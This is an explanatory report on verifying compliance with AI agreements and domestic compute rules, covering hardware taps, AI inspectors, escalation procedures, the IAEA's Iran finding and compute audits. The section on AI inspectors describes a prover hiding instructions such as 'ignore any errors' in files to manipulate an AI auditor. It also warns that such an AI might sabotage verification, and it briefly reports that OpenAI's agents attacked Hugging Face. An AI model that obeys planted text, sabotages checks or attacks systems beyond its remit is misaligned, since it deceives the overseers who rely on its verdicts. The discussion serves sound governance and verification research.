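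Whistleblowing is promising because leading AI models take a lot of people to build. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would is about 94%. With a team of 30, the chance falls to 26%, and a state would probably choose people much less likely to talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could meet employees regularly in person, let them confidentially compare some of their employer's claims with what they know, and offer rewards for reports.

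Layers can also strengthen each other. A prover might build a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to do this. An intelligence agency could watch those companies, or a whistleblower in one of them could report the project. As AI takes over more research and engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation, though Baker and colleagues expect that the organisation will still need some staff to run it and to build and maintain the data centres.

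## Who decides whether a rule was broken?

The evaluation environment can establish which model produced an answer, which is enough to judge compliance with some rules. If developers may run only approved models, the parties can keep a list of the approved models' hashes. The computers hash the weights that produced the answer and check whether the hash is on the list. Cankaya describes this as an unambiguous task. But changing even a single weight changes the hash, so a developer who fixes a small fault in an approved model has to get the new version approved.

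Other rules take judgement to apply. A charity might ask a chatbot for a persuasive email to pensioners, and so might a swindler planning a fraud. Deciding whether a new model belongs on the approved list also takes judgement.

Older arms agreements could often avoid this problem. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. They could decide which containers to X-ray by measuring them. Uppsala University (2026) similarly compares AI chips with sarin, a chemical weapon. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only need to know whether it is present, whereas AI chips have many lawful uses.

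Negotiators can turn some judgements into simpler checks. Shih and colleagues examine how broad goals can become concrete, checkable claims. For example, instead of banning fraud, an agreement could require companies to run a particular screening program on every conversation and refuse any request it flags. A computer can check whether a company did that. But a company would still be following the rule if it served a fraudster whom the program missed.

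### AI inspectors

Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, far too many for people to read. The prover also wouldn't want a rival's staff reading them. Instead, a language model could act as an AI inspector, reading the evidence inside the evaluation environment and giving a verdict.

Hausenloy and Li built a demonstration inspector with Anthropic's Claude. As Cankaya describes it, the inspector receives readings of a chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation. It decides whether the chip was training a model or running one, estimates the model's size, and reports its confidence and the readings it relied on. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures for it, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports them for a classifier that uses the same kind of readings. That classifier identified training correctly 98.2% of the time across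 nine types of chip. Against disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43%, which is worse than a coin toss, and 87%.

Readings like these don't show what the work was for. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested an inspector on questions that depend more on meaning, such as whether a company's private code does what the company claims. The verifier's AI breaks a broad question into simple ones and sends them to an auditor, a second AI that can search and read the prover's files. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and gives no reasons. The prover commits to a hash of every file before the audit starts, so it can't swap files halfway through.

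Rowstron ran the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Two of the five questions were about whether the code matched the paper. The other three were about whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was good enough for real use, and whether its cryptography was correct.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the code match its own paper? | 37 of 42 answers were "yes"; the five exceptions looked correct to Rowstron |
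| Does the code match a different paper, chosen at random? | All 42 answers were "no", as they should be |
| Do the answers about the code itself stay the same when the paper changes? | 18 of 63 changed |
| Does a coding tool with full access to the files agree? | It disagreed with 11 of 105 answers, all of them about the code itself |

The auditor did well when it could compare the code with a written description, but it was much less consistent when judging quality. When the paper was swapped, 29% of its answers about quality changed, although the code was the same and the swap should hardly have affected them. (Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is correct only for all 105 answers together.) Rowstron found that the changed answers were mostly borderline cases, but a dispute between governments would probably be about such a case.

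The true error rate is unknown. Rowstron didn't check every answer by hand, and the coding tool used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so both could have made the same mistakes. In one case the auditor judged a codebase complete, although the coding tool found that its source files contained no working code.

A prover can also try to manipulate the auditor through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in its files, such as "ignore any errors" in a comment. Rowstron accepts that the system can't prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. As a defence, the hashes tie the prover to the planted text, so the attempt leaves permanent evidence. But somebody has to look for that evidence, and they have no reason to if the attack succeeds and the result is clean.

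The prototype only imitated the secure processor that is meant to protect the auditor, and it sent the data it read to Google's model for analysis. Cankaya thinks the software could run in the evaluation environment instead, where three sets of computers check each other. But if each party uses its own AI inspector there, the inspectors will often disagree about borderline cases, and each disagreement blocks the result. The parties can get identical answers by all running the same inspector, but then one well-designed prompt injection will fool all three.

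The parties would also have to trust the inspector itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that AI could review all the code at high-risk organisations and report only what bears on compliance. It warns that such an AI might be open to manipulation, lack the necessary skill or even try to sabotage verification. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents to search its data for possible violations. That would be convenient, but a company that wanted to cheat would control the inspector. Scher and Thiergart think an AI evaluator that both sides trusted would be very useful, but say that having one depends on favourable developments in the technology.

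For now, AI inspectors look better suited to picking out records for people to examine than to making the final decision. Anthropic already works this way with Clio, its tool for studying how customers use Claude. According to Cankaya, Clio catches coordinated misuse and gives staff only high-level summaries, and Anthropic deliberately hasn't connected it to automatic enforcement. Even an inspector that only picks out records needs a low rate of false alarms, because people who have dismissed 50 alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next one, and a cheater can exploit that.

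### New questions for old records

Cankaya warns that people may find ways to game any single method of analysis, so the verifier should be able to re-examine old records with newer software.

But new software also lets the verifier ask questions that the prover never agreed to answer. If a company stores five years of conversations for checks on covert influence campaigns, a rival could later search them for engineers discussing delays at a chip factory. Daley warned in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that a state has to consider what its adversary "may infer from stored data using tomorrow's systems".

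Checking old records with a new method is easier to justify than checking them against a new rule. Running a better fraud detector on last year's conversations tests whether the prover kept a promise it had already made, much as a laboratory might run a new DNA test on old evidence. But if the parties ban a use this year and then search last year's conversations for it, they are looking for something that was allowed at the time.

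A purpose limit could address both problems. Every question would have to name the rule it tests, and only rules in force when the prover created the record would count. Running only software that both sides have signed would help enforce this limit, but a cheating prover could refuse to sign any program that would catch it. The two sides could let a third party settle such disputes, perhaps after running the program on invented conversations to see what it flags.

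They could also limit the number of questions. In Rowstron's system, an answer with four possible values reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. Four sessions could in theory reveal a 256-bit encryption key, so an agreement that lasts for years needs a limit on the total across all sessions.

A maximum retention period is a cruder protection. Once the prover has deleted the original data, no new program can examine it. The drawback is that a disguise then has to work for only two years, say, instead of ten. The parties could set different periods for different records. There is good reason to keep training records for a long time, because a forbidden model can stay in use for years after its training ends. Customers' conversations are more private, and most will matter less after a year or two.

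### When a check fails

Suppose the evaluation computers replay an answer using the batch size in the prover's log, 16, and the numbers don't match. They match perfectly with a batch size of 17. The mismatch would look the same whether a memory error changed the log, a software bug miscounted the requests, or the prover added a secret request to the batch. A single memory error could have turned 17 into 16 because the two numbers differ by only one digit in binary.

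Cankaya considers the details of the escalation procedure partly political and leaves them open. The parties could begin with tests that reveal nothing new and give wider access only if those tests don't explain the problem:

| Step | What happens | What it can show | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | All the computers rerun the check, on replacement hardware if necessary | Whether the evaluation equipment was faulty | Nobody; it happens automatically |
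| Compare | The computers check similar records from the same server | Whether the failures are random or follow a pattern | The verifier, up to an agreed number of records |
| Explain | The prover submits corrections and supporting records by a deadline | Whether an honest mistake accounts for the mismatch | The prover |
| Disclose | A few specialists from both sides read the disputed records inside the facility | Whether the explanation is believable | A neutral chair |
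| Inspect | Inspectors examine the servers and interview staff | Whether there is hidden equipment or undeclared work | A body that neither side controls alone |
| Decide | Representatives of the parties consider the findings | Whether the prover broke the rule | The parties |

In the example, repeating the check gives the same mismatch, so the evaluation equipment is probably working. The computers then compare other batches from that server. If the log is correct for all the other batches, a memory error is plausible. If the log is one short in every batch, the software probably miscounts. If it is one short only between two and four each morning, the verifier has good reason to be suspicious.

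The prover can then clear itself by producing the seventeenth request. If a customer sent it, the network tap hashed it on the way in, and the prover should still have the original. If the prover can't produce it, it has more to explain, and the specialists and inspectors take over. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes what inspectors could do at a data centre, including checking chips' identification numbers against the declared inventory and examining the records of large training runs.

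The verifier shouldn't be able to start the later steps alone, because it could fake a fault in its own computer to gain access to the prover's secrets, and the prover shouldn't be able to block them. Two existing treaties handle this with council votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's own council. Voting doesn't work with only two parties, so they would need automatic triggers, such as three unexplained failures in a month, or a third party with a casting vote.

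Some failures will never be explained, although Cankaya hopes for a procedure that always reaches an explanation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. The agreement should therefore specify in advance how many unexplained failures the parties will tolerate and what happens if the prover exceeds that number.

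### How arms control assigns the decision

In arms control, the people who collect the evidence usually don't make the final decision about whether a rule was broken. In the US, intelligence agencies are mainly responsible for monitoring what other states do. Policy officials are responsible for verification, which means judging whether that activity breaks an agreement and how much it matters. By these definitions, a network tap and an AI inspector would both be part of monitoring.

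The nuclear test ban treaty leaves the decision to individual states. It hasn't entered into force, but its International Data Centre in Vienna already processes readings from sensors around the world and sends the results to member states. Each government then judges whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion.

Who inspects depends largely on how many states take part. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty inspected them in 26%, and an outside body did so in 21%. If the United States and China followed the usual pattern for two parties, each would inspect the other, and there might be no neutral body to settle a dispute.

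Some proposals for AI would create such a body. In the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, *Article IX* would place auditors from an international agency inside selected organisations. They would report their findings to an Executive Council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Daley suggests a technical secretariat, run jointly by both governments, that would compare reports of chip use with other evidence and request access when something looked wrong.

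Staffing such a body could be difficult. Uppsala University estimates that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million.

### The finding against Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates collecting evidence from judging compliance within one organisation. Inspectors gather evidence, the Director General reports it, and a Board of Governors from 35 member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations.

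In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment of nuclear material that Iran might have failed to declare. Grossi delivered it in May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board responded on 12 June with a resolution of the same title, which cites Grossi's conclusion that Iran hadn't declared nuclear material and activities at three sites. Inspectors couldn't tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared material or still had it outside their supervision.

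The Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly constituted non-compliance. It said the agency couldn't verify that no material had been diverted to a weapon, but it didn't find that any had been. The Board could rule against Iran without proving what had happened to the material, because Iran had a duty to help inspectors find out. An AI agreement could likewise give the prover a duty to explain a failed check, so that the verifier wouldn't have to prove that a secret training run took place.

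The decision was also openly political. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it and 11 abstained, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, as Murphy reported in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations* (2025). Iran called the resolution politically motivated and said that none of the agency's own reports had mentioned non-compliance or diversion, according to Iran International. Separating the roles makes this defence possible, because when inspectors only describe what they found, the accused state can say that the accusation came only from its rivals.

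The process was also slow. The Board had already adopted five resolutions since 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate, yet in June 2025 it still postponed its report to the UN Security Council. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it repeated the finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but still said only that it stood ready to address the report. On 9 September 2026 it voted to refer the case, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto action in the Security Council.

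Almost 15 months passed between the finding and the referral. In that time, a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips could complete about seven training runs of GPT-4's estimated size. An AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines, or temporary measures that take effect before the final decision, such as pausing the disputed work.

We can't tell from this case whether the finding alone would have changed Iran's behaviour, because Israel attacked Iran the next day and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then restricted cooperation. In November 2026 the agency still couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

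### Three inspections or seven?

Governments also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Daley's example in War on the Rocks is the negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted some inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty the government was willing to accept rather than a scientific calculation, and inspections were also opportunities to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

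An AI agreement would involve similar choices, such as how many challenges to allow each month and how many unexplained failures to tolerate. A government can use statistics to estimate how likely it is to miss a violation with 3,000 checks, but not to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Daley argues that more checks on AI give the verifier more assurance but also expose more about the prover. Even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. If the prover releases less information to protect itself, the verifier is less certain, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that uncertainty to demand more checks. Better AI makes this cycle harder to escape, because the tools that detect violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data.

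Daley's answer is "filterability", which means that the prover should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, and that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Daley considers this unproven against a hostile state. Cankaya's design partly achieves it, since the prover can watch everything that leaves the taps and the evaluation environment. Releasing results in batches on a fixed schedule would also hide the timing of experiments. But the protection weakens when a check fails, because each further step of an investigation reveals more. A prover with valuable secrets may therefore fear a false alarm almost as much as a correct one.

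Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. A government that expects a lasting advantage from being ahead has little reason to give the other that warning, however well the system protects its secrets.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification between the two countries, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they consider how the countries could develop methods that both trust. AI inspectors would be a sensible place to start. Researchers from both countries could write thousands of fictional conversations, hide known violations in some of them and measure how often an inspector misjudges a conversation, without either side having to reveal a real record.

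## How does the separation work between companies and domestic regulators?

A regulator has powers over a company that no government has over a rival state. It can demand documents, question staff under oath and ask a court to punish a company that lies. Cankaya assumes that rival states can't agree to trust any digital part of the system, but a company and its regulator can usually agree on an ordinary commercial server. An auditor can then read the company's records without a specially guarded room and three sets of computers.

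Employees can also report violations at much less risk than in the international case, where an engineer who exposes a government's secret training run to a foreign inspector might be charged with treason. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who disclose serious health and safety risks from AI models and lets the state's Attorney General enforce penalties, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which strengthens the rules on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

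But legal powers deter cheating only if the penalties are large enough. SB 315 allows fines of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, $3 million pays for about an hour and a half of computing. Even if the state were certain to catch a violation, a single fine of that size would hardly matter to a company that expected the violation to put it weeks ahead of its competitors.

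### A log of every chip-hour

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. Outsiders would first need to know how many chips that research uses, so companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

The company starts by logging every workload in a database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work:

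- **Research and development:** who owns the job, which code and datasets it uses, and which other jobs or AI agents it started.
- **Answers to customers:** the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later uses the answers for training.
- **Inference for the company's own use:** much the same details, plus a link to any research jobs that the model launched.
- **Monitoring:** the model that does the monitoring, and a link to the work it monitors.

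The links help because AI agents now start research jobs themselves. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 40 experiments, the auditor can follow the links from the request to all 40.

The database also includes transcripts of the model's conversations, except for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose conversations the company doesn't keep. For those customers, an auditor would have the account and the number of tokens but not the text. A company could try to exploit this by running its own research through an account that looked like a customer's. To catch this, the auditor would have to check who owned the account and whether anyone had paid the bill.

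Next, the company converts all the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 600,000 hours on new chips for research and one million hours on H100s for customers. If a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 60% of the total:

(600,000 × 2.5) ÷ (600,000 × 2.5 + 1,000,000) = 60%

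If the company counts each new chip as only two H100s, the share falls to about 55%, although nothing has changed in the data centre. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion rates.

### Sorting research from everything else

The company then uses AI and human reviewers to sort its workloads into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work. Capabilities work includes training better models, running experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, and any inference that supports these. A project that helps with safety but also makes models more capable counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because chips had broken down, were kept as spares, or hadn't yet entered service.

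Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might disclose before and after it shifted its compute:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer answers later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

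Customer answers that the company uses for training count towards capabilities, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

The broad definition of capabilities makes it harder to pass off ordinary research as safety work, but it can also discourage honest companies from doing safety work. Under a cap, a safety project that slightly improved the model would compete for the same chips as a project that did nothing for safety. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls for accounting standards that avoid such disincentives while leaving little room for gaming.

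The company records and classifies the evidence, and the auditor becomes involved only afterwards. An employee who mislabels a job can therefore corrupt the record at the start, whereas a network tap records everything without interpreting it. The company also controls the database, though it could at least commit to each day's log by sending the auditor a hash. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) makes a similar case for keeping records as events happen, and warns that oversight without them begins too late.

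The public would receive much less information than the auditor. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, with the overall compute allocation, the auditing method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but weighted towards those that use more compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, though someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description.

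### How accurate could the disclosures be?

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure.

Whether that is accurate enough depends on the limit. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That is still far below the 66% in their example, so even an imperfect audit could confirm a large shift, but it couldn't reliably enforce the cap to within a few percentage points. Larsen and Dean also say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

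*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into two checks: whether the compute it can examine was used as the company claims, and whether the company has other compute it hasn't shown the auditor. A company's suppliers can help with the second check, which is a domestic version of compute accounting. If a cloud provider's invoices show two million chip-hours and the log contains 1.8 million, the company has to explain the other 200,000.

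Invoices for chips won't reveal every kind of outside help. A company could use a competitor's public model to do its research, and the computing would then appear in the competitor's log as service to a customer. Lifland lists this among the things an auditor would have to check. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about outside compute and misclassified research, because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They want companies to state in each report that they haven't done either, so that a company that did would be making a false statement.

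A simpler rule would make classification easier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause on improving leading models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference. The auditor would not have to decide whether an experiment was mainly about safety, but would still have to check that the inference wasn't producing training data. The Institute for Progress proposes that companies move resources out of risky research only after automated AI research passes an agreed threshold. A company would still need a working log beforehand, or nobody could tell whether it had moved the resources.

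### What a cloud provider can see

Many AI developers rent chips, and the chips' owners already keep records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and the government. The paper considers whether providers could verify customers' identities, distinguish types of workload and add up the compute each customer uses.

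A provider can do much of this without reading a customer's prompts, datasets or weights. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents, what type they are and for how long. This is enough to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second:

10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

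SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the provider can rule out a run of that size on these chips alone. If the customer rented 25,000 chips for 90 days, the maximum would be about 1.9 × 10^26, and the provider would need to know how close to peak speed the chips ran. The total would be below the threshold at 40% of peak speed but above it at 60%. Power readings would help the provider estimate this, and traffic between servers would help distinguish training from inference, but neither would show whether a research job was about safety.

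A customer can also hide a large run by renting 10,000 chips from each of three providers. Each provider would calculate a maximum of 5 × 10^25 operations, while the total could reach 1.6 × 10^26. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic that cloud providers could detect customers who split or modify workloads to avoid regulation. But when a run is split between providers, someone has to combine their records, and a regulator is better placed to do that than three competitors.

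Evidence from providers has limits. A provider that reports its largest customer may lose that customer, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider. But when a developer rents, a false log has to match another company's accounts to go undetected. Anthropic, for example, has about $800 billion in chip contracts, according to Downing, so its suppliers should have plenty of records to compare with its own.

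The United States has started to use cloud providers in this way for export controls. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule, issued on 16 November 2026, on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If a data centre doesn't answer questions about its customers, the government treats it as potentially in violation. As ChinaTalk reads the rule, it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. The rule concerns who uses the chips, so a provider can comply without knowing what its customers compute.

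### Who holds and judges the evidence today?

Existing laws and promises give outsiders some access to AI companies, but few of them deal with compute directly:

| Arrangement | Who holds the evidence | Who judges it | What it covers about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must give an auditor access | An auditor that the developer hires; the Attorney General enforces | A training threshold determines which models count |
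| California SB 53 and AB 1405 | The developer | The Attorney General; enrolled auditors where a law calls for an audit | The same kind of threshold |
| EU AI Act | The developer, which must provide it on request | The European Commission | The compute used to train a model |
| White House accord | The company | A board committee and an outside auditor | Nothing in the reported terms |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The evaluators | Only what their access includes |
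| Dean and Larsen's proposal | The company | An independent auditor | How the company divides all its compute |

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of any American state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It tests whether they comply with the act, including their published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

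California has concentrated on the auditors. CIO Dive reported that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence and integrity, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, AB 1405 sets minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. So the registry can improve audits but doesn't itself require companies to commission them.

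The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct access. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute they used for training, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. They could help the Commission check how much compute a developer used for a particular model, but the Act doesn't require developers to account regularly for everything else their chips did.

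Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Congress may eventually require more, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

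Embedded evaluators work inside a company but answer to an outside organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that include such evaluators, with "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. OpenAI has said that it will allow at least some form of them, according to the newsletter writer thezvi. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. An evaluator with access to the job logs could check whether the chips had done no such training in that time, which would be impossible by testing only finished models.

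A company could bring compute into these arrangements without a new law. Dean and Larsen suggest including the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish. If the same framework applied in Illinois, the annual audit might cover the compute figures too. Dean and Larsen would eventually like the disclosure to go through a channel with heavier liability, such as financial reporting.

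A company can publish a rough breakdown of its compute spending in a stock-market filing, as Anthropic did. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and it estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. These figures are in dollars and don't separate safety research from capabilities work. But investors rely on them, and in October 2026 the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that the agency would act against inaccurate AI disclosures, as National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) reported.

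### When the audited company pays

Under SB 315, the developer hires its own auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may not be hired again, and there are only a few large AI developers to work for. The risk of losing a client could influence an auditor even if nobody mentions it, especially in borderline cases such as whether a project counts as capabilities research.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people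 repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

A state could do the same with AI companies by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning it an auditor at random from a registry. California's registry would be a useful starting point. The March 2026 version of AB 1405 prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information, and made a state agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. But random assignment requires several qualified auditors, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as having a "monopoly on trust".

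Repeating the measurements would also be harder than in Gujarat, because anyone can take a second sample from a chimney, but the evidence about a training run is on the company's computers. METR faced a similar problem when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text it could process, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. METR also spent about $400,000 on the analysis. An auditor shouldn't have to depend on the company it is auditing for the computing it needs. A regulator could require the company to supply a copy of its logs, and pay for the auditor to examine them on separate computers.

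## How much of this has been built and tested?

A component that works in a laboratory may fail in a data centre, where it has to run alongside other equipment and real customers' jobs. Even a complete system that works there may fail when somebody attacks it. For an agreement between rival states, testing against attack matters most, because a cheating state would look for the weakest connection, such as an unguarded cable that bypasses the tap.

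By December 2026, researchers had shown several components working in laboratories. Amodo was building a complete system for checking inference, and Lucid Computing, a startup that sells verification technology, had announced another system. No published result shows that a complete system has withstood an attack by an independent team.

| Part of the system | Furthest stage with public results |
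|---|---|
| Network tap that hashes all traffic | Software simulation; most parts exist separately |
| Re-execution of inference | Laboratory tests on real AI chips |
| Re-execution of training | Laboratory tests on small models |
| Memory wipe | Laboratory tests on parts of a server |
| Bandwidth limit | Laboratory prototype with four chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Laboratory prototype |
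| Evaluation environment with three sets of computers | Design |
| Guarantee processor that can stop a chip | Design |
| Taps combined with re-execution | Pilot under construction on one rack |
| Attestation combined with power and network monitoring | Planned test on 16 chips |

FlashProve is a working prototype with public code. Its creators label it an unmaintained research artefact, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial services, according to Ticong. The team proved mathematically that the protocol is secure but doesn't promise that the paper, the proven protocol and the running code all match, Help Net Security reports.

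Amodo also publishes a status report on the field, the Verification SitRep, which grades the technologies needed for re-execution. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the grades. The algorithms have made significant progress, but Amodo rates these parts as "not on track":

- the security of the servers that rerun the work
- the reporting of results
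- assurance that the taps are installed correctly
- physical security and audits

Red-teaming, in which specialists try to break a system on its owner's behalf, hasn't started for re-execution. These gaps are serious because the algorithms can't make up for them. If a technician taps the wrong cable, every replayed record can match while the forbidden work passes through another cable. Amodo and Lucid work on filling these gaps, so they have an interest in drawing attention to them, but the grades fit the public results.

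### Lucid's plan for an attacked pilot

Lucid plans to install its system in a European research institute that receives government funding and runs computing clusters. The first version covers two servers with eight H100 chips each, which will continue to run real jobs. It will test three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Main evidence | One of the planned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where the operator says they are | A control board that starts before the server, checks its firmware and gives it a fixed identity | Replacing the memory that holds the firmware |
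| The chips did the declared jobs | Signed power readings and network measurements, compared with a manifest | Falsifying the power readings |
| The server loaded the declared model | Attestation by the main processor and the AI chips | Forging the attestation |

A separate computer inside the cluster compares the evidence with the manifest, applies the agreed rules and issues a receipt. A hash links each receipt to the previous one, so nobody can remove one without detection. The system never copies or keeps the full traffic.

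This design protects customers' privacy better than an archive of every conversation, but it moves part of the judgement back into the data centre. A later auditor could check the receipts but couldn't rerun an old answer or search old conversations for a newly discovered kind of fraud. Lucid also plans to build prototypes for re-execution and have specialists attack them in its partners' clusters.

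The most useful part of the plan may be its division of work. Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute decides how to attack it and doesn't show Lucid the test plan in advance. Both sides agree on the publication rules before testing begins, and they will publish the results even if the system fails. This gives Lucid less chance to prepare for particular tests or hide a bad result.

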